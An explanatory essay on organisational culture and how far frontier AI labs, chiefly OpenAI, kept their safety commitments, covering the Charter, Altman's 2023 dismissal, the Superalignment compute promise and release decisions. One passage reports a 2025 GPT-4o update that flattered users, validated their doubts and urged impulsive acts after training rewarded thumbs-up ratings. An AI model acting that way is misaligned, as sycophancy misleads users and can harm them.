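# Organisational culture and safety commitments at frontier AI developers

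## What organisational culture is, and how stated values can be tested

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five have published safety commitments, which are promises to limit the harm their products might do. In most cases, the company that wrote a commitment also decides whether it has kept it.

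One kind of promise is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Labs have also pledged staff and computing power to safety research, promised to be open about risks and test results, and declared support for government regulation. Some have ruled out certain military uses of their technology.

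Organisational culture is the set of shared habits, assumptions and rewards, written or unwritten, that shape how people in an organisation act. Along with the law and competitors, it influences whether a company keeps its commitments.

### Schein's three levels

Much of the research on organisational culture starts from the work of Edgar Schein, a management scholar at MIT. His 1984 article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, "Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture", defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while coping with its problems. The assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

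*Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010; first published in 1985) divides culture into three levels according to how easily an outsider can see them. Artifacts are everything a visitor sees and hears, including offices, dress, rituals, the organisation chart and behaviour. Schein also counts published lists of values as artifacts. Espoused beliefs and values are what members say they ought to do, and why. Basic assumptions are the deepest level. Members hold them so firmly that they no longer discuss them, and they see a colleague who does not share them as a foreigner or as crazy.

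Most assumptions began as somebody's proposal. In Schein's example, sales are falling at a young business and a manager says that the firm must advertise more. At first, the group treats this as only her opinion. If it follows her advice and sales recover, and this happens repeatedly, people forget that they were ever unsure. Other beliefs can't be tested this way because nobody can measure whether they work. Schein includes moral beliefs and much of corporate strategy among them. Members confirm these beliefs by agreeing with one another, and anyone who disagrees risks what he calls "excommunication". The belief that one's own lab will build a dangerous technology more safely than its rivals would is surely of this kind, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab.

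An organisation's stated values can differ from its behaviour for years. Hewlett-Packard's famous "The HP Way" praised consensus and teamwork, yet engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, on whom Schein draws, described the same gap in individuals in 1974. The infed.org essay *Chris Argyris* explains their terms. People asked how they would act in a situation give their espoused theory, the one they claim to follow. Their behaviour follows their theory-in-use, which they may be unable to state. For example, a manager bored with paperwork might rush out of the office to get away from it, but say, and half believe, that he is leaving because a client has a "crisis".

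An organisation's stated values are what it says it cares about, and its practised values are what its choices show it cares about. A gap between the two does not prove that anybody lied, because an executive can be sincere about safety and still run a company that habitually rewards speed. Arguments over whether the leaders of AI labs "really mean it" mostly overlook this possibility.

An organisation's underlying assumptions are hard to identify from outside. Schein thinks it is dangerous to infer them from artifacts alone, because observers project their own assumptions. For example, someone who equates informality with idleness will see a relaxed office as inefficient. In a passage quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, he advises looking for places where policies and behaviour conflict with the espoused values, and then asking what drives the behaviour. Outsiders cannot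 sit in on meetings at an AI lab, but such conflicts do become public.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that determines how much weight its members give to risk against speed, cost and profit. The term comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a 1986 report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant but did not define it. The panel later defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues are an overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

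In 1986 the panel had blamed the accident mainly on the plant's operators. By 1992, with more information, it mainly blamed the reactor's design, but it kept and widened its finding about culture. It now held that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture" (quoted in *much ado about safety culture*, 2006), both at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. The finding may have survived this change in the explanation of the accident partly because it identified a deep cause and partly because it was vague.

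The panel expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it described signs of a safety culture that an inspector could look for. These include a policy that puts safety above production schedules where the two conflict, enough experienced staff to work without rushing, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and managers who respond when staff ask questions. The panel also warned that people can follow good procedures mechanically and still lack a safety culture, which is one reason nobody can simply install one.

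### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Safety margins can wear away while everybody follows the procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On that cold morning, two rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

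Engineers had known of trouble with the rings for more than four years. The design allowed for no damage to them, but one came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. The engineers calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this one had and still seal, noted that a second ring stood behind the first, and classed the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again safely. When later flights brought back more damage, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design. In 1985, after one primary ring had failed to seal and gas had damaged the ring behind it, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for flight after flight.

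The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, advised against flying in weather colder than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their data, which were thin, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, rather than knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. Over the years, their sense of what was normal had shifted. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated departures from a safety rule come to seem acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply her work and other disaster research to AI. They stress that people across NASA and its contractors knew of the danger, but that social, political and economic conditions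 obscured it. They see similar preconditions for disaster across the information technology sector, including permanent rush work and cultures of "no bad news", though they argue largely by analogy with earlier ones.

The idea is prone to hindsight bias. Engineers in any complex programme accept anomalies, and they are usually right to. A lab that relaxes a limit after a year of safe use may have learned where the real margin lies, or it may be in NASA's position in 1984. An observer can't tell which from a single relaxation. It is a worse sign if the company relaxes limits repeatedly and justifies each change by pointing to the one before.

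### Do declared values predict behaviour?

Researchers have tested whether outsiders can learn anything from a company's declared values. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, collected the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, listed on their websites between June and October 2011. About 85 per cent listed some. Innovation was the most common, listed by 80 per cent of firms, followed by integrity and respect at 70 per cent.

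The three economists then looked for a link between these advertised values and four measures of firm performance: return on sales, Tobin's q (roughly, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets), customer satisfaction and the frequency of class action suits. They found a link only with customer satisfaction. They suggest that firms may advertise values mainly to their customers, or that much of this advertising may be "cheap talk", since posting a claim on a website costs almost nothing and most firms will do it however they behave internally.

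To measure the values employees experience at work, the study used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The sample covered 679 for-profit companies between 2007 and 2011, with answers from about 410,000 full-time employees. They rated, from 1 to 5, how true it was that "Management's actions match its words" and that "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". This time, integrity was linked to performance. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability 0.09 standard deviations higher.

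Contented employees may rate everything highly, so the economists controlled for answers to statements that have little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe. The link held, but it is modest, and the sample included only companies that had applied for a place on a list of best employers. The economists also say that the link does not prove causation. They found that publicly traded firms scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. They suspect that stock markets undervalue integrity in the short term, which would tempt managers to neglect it.

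In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), Sull, Turconi and Sull compared companies' official values with what employees said about them. They used the published values of more than 500 large organisations and 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. They measured a company's emphasis on each value by dividing 100 per cent by the number of values it listed, so innovation counted for 25 per cent at a firm that named four values and about 5 per cent at one that named nineteen. They then ranked each company within its industry. For each of nine common values, they calculated the share of employees mentioning it in their reviews who spoke of it positively. The correlations between a company's emphasis on a value and how positively employees spoke of it were all very weak, and four of them (collaboration,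 customer orientation, execution and diversity) were negative.

People who post reviews are not a random sample of the staff, and a reviewer's idea of "integrity" may differ from the company's. Still, the result fits some well-known cases, such as Boeing's. The company listed integrity, quality and safety among its "enduring values". Yet Kroll and colleagues recount that, under business pressure, it suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 before fatal accidents grounded the fleet.

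A company's declared values may be true, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from them without other evidence. Safety commitments at AI labs are more useful in one respect, because many of them are specific. A value such as "integrity" doesn't rule out any particular action, whereas a promise to hold back a model with a named capability does, and an outsider can sometimes see whether the company kept that promise.

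### Four tests of a promise

Four tests follow from this research and apply to any company and any promise: whether the company gave something up to keep the promise, whether it committed money and staff to it, whether it changed the wording when the promise began to restrict what it could do, and what happened to employees who cited the promise.

All four depend on what outsiders can find out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Without such audits, most of the evidence comes from the companies, journalists and former employees.

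Any company can state its values on a web page, so the losses it accepts to uphold them, such as a delayed launch or a refused contract, are better evidence of its commitment. Guiso and colleagues argue that the point of making something a value is that employees stop trading it off against profit, and an accepted loss is the visible sign of this. But the test works only when keeping a promise conflicts with the company's interests, so a company that has never faced such a conflict remains untested. Losses are also easy to misread. A lab may hold back a model because it is unfinished or because computing power is short, and give safety as the reason. A refusal that loses one customer may also attract others.

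Budgets and headcounts show priorities over months and years, which a single brave decision cannot. The IAEA panel asked for enough staff, funding and equipment for people to do safety work without undue haste or pressure. If a pledge includes a number, such as a share of the company's computing power, outsiders can check whether the company kept it, provided they can get the figures. However, spending measures only inputs. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, without connecting it to any reduction in risk, and such an organisation can still have a large safety staff. The term "safety research" is also broad. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer in some ways and easier to sell, and the company chooses whether to count that work as safety spending.

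Changes to the text are the easiest evidence to get. If a company keeps its old versions public, or someone else has saved them, anyone can compare them with the new one to see what the company removed and when. It is much harder to establish why. Argyris and Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation corrects its errors but keeps its aims, as a thermostat does, from double-loop learning, in which it revises the underlying norms and aims. A company that drops a rule because experience has shown that it protects nobody is learning in the double-loop sense, as it should, but a company that drops a rule because its next model would break it can publish the same revision. The timing of the change helps to distinguish the two cases, as does checking whether the new wording would have stopped anything the company wanted to do. An unchanged text proves little, since a company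 can ignore a promise it has left in place, or word it so loosely that nothing could count as a breach.

How a company treats employees who invoke a promise comes closest to what Schein means by basic assumptions. If a researcher cites the safety policy against a launch and her managers take the objection seriously, the policy is part of how the company works. If she loses her project, the colleagues who stay learn that the company's theory-in-use differs from its policy. Individual cases are hard to interpret, though. People leave because they are tired or because a rival pays more, managers may have reasons for a dismissal that they cannot lawfully discuss, and a departing critic is arguing her own side. Some leavers have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, so their silence may reflect the contract rather than contentment. Other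 staff decide not to object after seeing what happened to the last person who did, and their silence leaves no record.

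## OpenAI's charter, the dismissal of Sam Altman and the Superalignment team

OpenAI wrote its early promises into its legal structure as well as its publications, so outsiders can compare those promises with contracts, board decisions and, since 2025, sworn testimony.

### The founding promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their duty to its mission. Musk gave $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. His co-founders refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he left the board that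 year.

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018. The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. It expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

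The charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Few companies have promised to give up so much, but OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, how likely they are to succeed, and what assistance means, which it left to "case-by-case agreements".

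In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, took investment from Microsoft and capped investors' returns. OpenAI presented the cap as a safety measure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that without one it would have a reason to "capture value without bound" and might release something catastrophically dangerous.

Microsoft's investment may have weakened the charter's promise to assist a rival almost at once. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*, based partly on notes by Dario Amodei, a former senior researcher at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, Amodei had pushed for the clause on assisting a rival and made it his top safety demand in the Microsoft negotiations, but found as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. If so, Microsoft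 had both the power and a strong reason to block the promise from 2019, while the charter's public text stayed the same.

Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. His notes form part of what Farrow and Marantz call "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever, then chief scientist, also remembered a power struggle. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he recalled that Amodei wanted to run all research at OpenAI and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he did not know the exact conditions but thought them unfair. Both accounts could be true, since people who disagree about safety at a company usually also disagree about who should run it.

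### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. By autumn 2023 its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until departures had left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them.

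On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Murati would be interim chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported the next day that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example. Brockman quit within hours. Three more people then resigned, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

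That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and a call with both Amodeis, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

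McCauley testified that she heard reports at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Murati, who had supplied the evidence against him, was by now working for his return.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's account of the week.

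On Monday Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to resign and join the subsidiary unless the board stepped down and brought Altman back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that over 750 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

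The two sides agreed on Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who stayed on.

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the company's finances, and that his conduct had not required it. Tech Brew reports that the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders have only the company's summary.

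### Mission, money or a badly explained dismissal

McCauley and Toner both described a board that could not do its job. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Toner testified that she had learnt of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act had led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The nonprofit's directors did not run the company and depended on what its managers told them, so for them a complaint about candour was also about safety.

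The memo's most direct safety allegation is weaker. It was that Altman had misled Murati about whether OpenAI's deployment safety board needed to review the GPT-4 Turbo model. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, Sutskever did not know whether the board had reviewed the model or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had relied on Murati. He had not spoken to several people named in the memo because "it didn't occur to me", and he said he had since learnt "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Yet he did not take back his judgement of Altman and repeated it at the trial in May 2026, as described in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

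For the directors, loyalty to the mission could mean accepting the company's ruin. Sutskever recalled that when executives told them OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray the mission, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her position follows from the Charter, which makes humanity, rather than the company, the beneficiary, but it was very unlikely to win over the staff.

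When the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's staff had money at stake because the company was preparing to let them sell shares to investors, and its collapse would have ended the sale. OpenAI later completed the deal at a valuation of $80 billion, according to a press report listed by Gwern, an independent writer.

Employees could also sign the letter out of loyalty to OpenAI's mission. According to an account carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees who owned shares and believed in the mission had both a financial reason and a principled reason to sign, so the letter can't show which motive prevailed and is a poor test of the values they acted on.

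The directors explained themselves badly. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because they were inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". The board had kept the memo secret from Altman, and that secrecy left it with little it was willing to show anyone, even Shear, whom it had just hired.

A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of the staff, but Microsoft could still have hired almost everyone within days, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any employees. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal could last only if employees and investors accepted it. When the dispute ended, three of the four directors who had acted against him lost their seats, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

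### The promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July, four months before the crisis, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction, and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute means computing power, mainly from specialised chips called GPUs.

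Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

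Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements. Neither the company nor the two executives answered his questions. Five of the sources said the shortages were worst after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped coming to work and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another disagreed, saying the shortages had existed from the start. This disagreement matters for any cultural explanation, because in the first account OpenAI stopped supporting the work after a power struggle, while in the second it never gave the work the priority it had announced.

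Leike resigned in May 2024 and published his reasons. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the previous years, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", at times "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other work in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike still urged his former colleagues to "ship" the cultural change he thought OpenAI needed.

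Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described a different approach, with much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on systems that did not yet exist. Researchers can reasonably prefer that approach, but it was not what the company had promised the compute for, and Altman and Brockman did not explain why requests for compute had been refused.

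OpenAI later interpreted its compute commitment more broadly. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, since its passage on the new team included the line "we expect many teams to contribute". However, OpenAI had offered the compute for aligning superintelligence, not for safety work in general. Under the broader interpretation, the company can count safety work on its current products, which it would have to do anyway to sell them.

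OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, a fixed quantity that becomes a smaller share of the total as the company's compute grows. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and the rest at the end. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year and it delivered the promised quantity in four equal parts, the last part would be about 0.6 per cent of the company's compute at that time.

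OpenAI gave itself four years to provide the compute it promised, so it could still meet the letter of that promise by July 2027, though outsiders would need its usage figures to check. Even so, the promise does badly when judged by the resources the company provided. The team it created to lead the work asked for compute, did not get it and was disbanded within a year.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

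Besides the Superalignment team's leaders, Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

In October Miles Brundage resigned. He led AGI Readiness, a team that worked on how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage said that he wanted to research and publish more freely, and that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. The company publicly supported his decision, dissolved the team and invited its members to look for other jobs inside OpenAI. Campbell, a member of the team, said that it had been especially worried about a few companies controlling most AI capability. She found no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. By her account, about half of her colleagues also left. She told the jury that without such work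 it "would be difficult to achieve the mission".

OpenAI had meanwhile set up a Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam, a long-serving researcher, to promote the company's mission among its staff and the public. It disbanded the small team in February 2026, described the change as routine reorganisation, and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that three months later he testified at the trial that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million.

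OpenAI dissolved three teams with a long-term remit in under two years, and each time it said in effect that the work would continue elsewhere in the organisation. That is possible. Fast-growing companies often reorganise, and moving safety researchers closer to the engineers who build the models may even help them. But the nuclear safety panel wanted a safety unit that reports to senior management because such a unit has a budget and a leader who can object to a decision. Researchers scattered across product teams answer to managers who have launch dates to meet. In two of the three teams, many of the specialists chose to leave rather than accept the new arrangement.

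### The public benefit corporation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep appointing the company's directors and that a safety committee could halt a model's release.

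The nonprofit also kept a stake that OpenAI's side valued at $200 billion at the trial, a little under a quarter of the company's $852 billion value. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked David Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, answered that OpenAI could have had more. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value both in 2025 and in a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and his opinions rested on facts that they still had to prove.

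OpenAI argues that it could not have built anything without this capital. Its lawyers played testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that even Altman's critics thought huge outside investment was necessary. OpenAI had also anticipated a need for money in its Charter. Campbell conceded that commercial AI products require vast computing power, but she thought it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

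OpenAI's handling of its profit cap fits the third test, which is whether a company rewords its promises once they begin to restrict it. OpenAI had described the cap as protection against reckless releases, but gave it up when investors wanted ordinary shares. It did put other protections in place, and the safety committee's power to stop a release addresses that danger more directly than a limit on profits did. It is unclear whether the committee would use that power to stop a profitable model.

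Another change in wording, the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, attracted more attention than it deserves. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in the nonprofit's annual tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the loss of the word to the restructuring. The 2018 Charter's mission sentence never contained "safely" and is almost the same as the new one, and the Charter's separate safety commitments remained.

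In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that omitted the Charter's promise to assist a rival, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman wrote that same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality which "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Two months later the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, so the company can cite either text. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, insiders say that the Charter no longer guides what OpenAI does.

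### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, a year after founding a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit structure undone. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew of the plans and was suing because he had failed to get control. Musk conceded on the stand that he had known of early talks about a for-profit company, but said Altman had assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

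The three-week trial in Oakland, California, made much of the evidence about 2023 public for the first time. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and argued that he had resisted Musk because no one person should control AGI.

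Brockman also testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever that his was worth about $7 billion. These are 2026 values, so they are not evidence of what either man was thinking in 2023. But the Charter promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees, and the people best placed to judge whether a model is ready for release now have fortunes that depend on the company's growth.

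On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the breach of trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. According to International Business Times, the advisory jury concluded that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

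The jurors decided only the question of timing, as Daily Journal reported in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. They did not endorse either side's account of the dispute. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", and that OpenAI is a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that only the date was in doubt. He announced that he would appeal.

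## OpenAI's release and training decisions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

The lawsuit was about who should own and control OpenAI. The company's decisions about individual models are better evidence of its safety culture, because every launch has a planned date, a commercial reason to meet it, and people whose job is to raise objections.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous employees, that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to keep the launch date, and had invited staff to a celebration before it had the results. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement reprinted in *Openai safety concerns agi*, that OpenAI was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

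OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, five months before it launched GPT-4o. Under the framework, a Preparedness team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. Both could advise against a launch, but the company's leaders made the decision.

A short test can still be good, since many tests run automatically. GPT-4o also caused no disaster of the kind these tests are meant to detect. If the employees' account is right, the invitation is more worrying, because it suggests that the leaders did not expect any result to change their plans.

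In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to stop a release, The Verge reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member, so at least on paper, someone other than him could now block a release.

### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

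OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model gradually learns to produce answers that score well. For this update, the company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could favour flattery because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

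Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, also seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers launched the update because of the good test results, despite their colleagues' unease, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

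The testers could comment on the launch but had no power to block it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and did not check whether the model agreed too eagerly with well-meaning ones. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of such a test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. To its credit, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published the embarrassing details, including the testers' warning, which outsiders would probably never have learnt about otherwise.

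OpenAI also made a new promise to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on human judgement if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. The promise is specific enough that a breach would be visible, and in September 2026 the company faced a case to which it applied.

### The Preparedness Framework and its 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced its safety framework with a second version ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

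Each risk category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are.

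Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests. It then reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends for or against release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. He can decide without them, and OpenAI has stated that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse his decision, but no employee whose main job is safety can stop a launch that he wants.

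The 2025 version also relied more on automated testing, which OpenAI justified by its faster releases. Quick testing, which had embarrassed the company when done under deadline in 2024, thus became official policy. OpenAI may have been right that this was the only practical way to test so many models, and it kept the option of slower expert studies. It also dropped persuasion from the list of tracked capabilities, arguing that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed other remedies. Ten days later, OpenAI released an update that encouraged users' harmful impulses, a problem the framework did not address.

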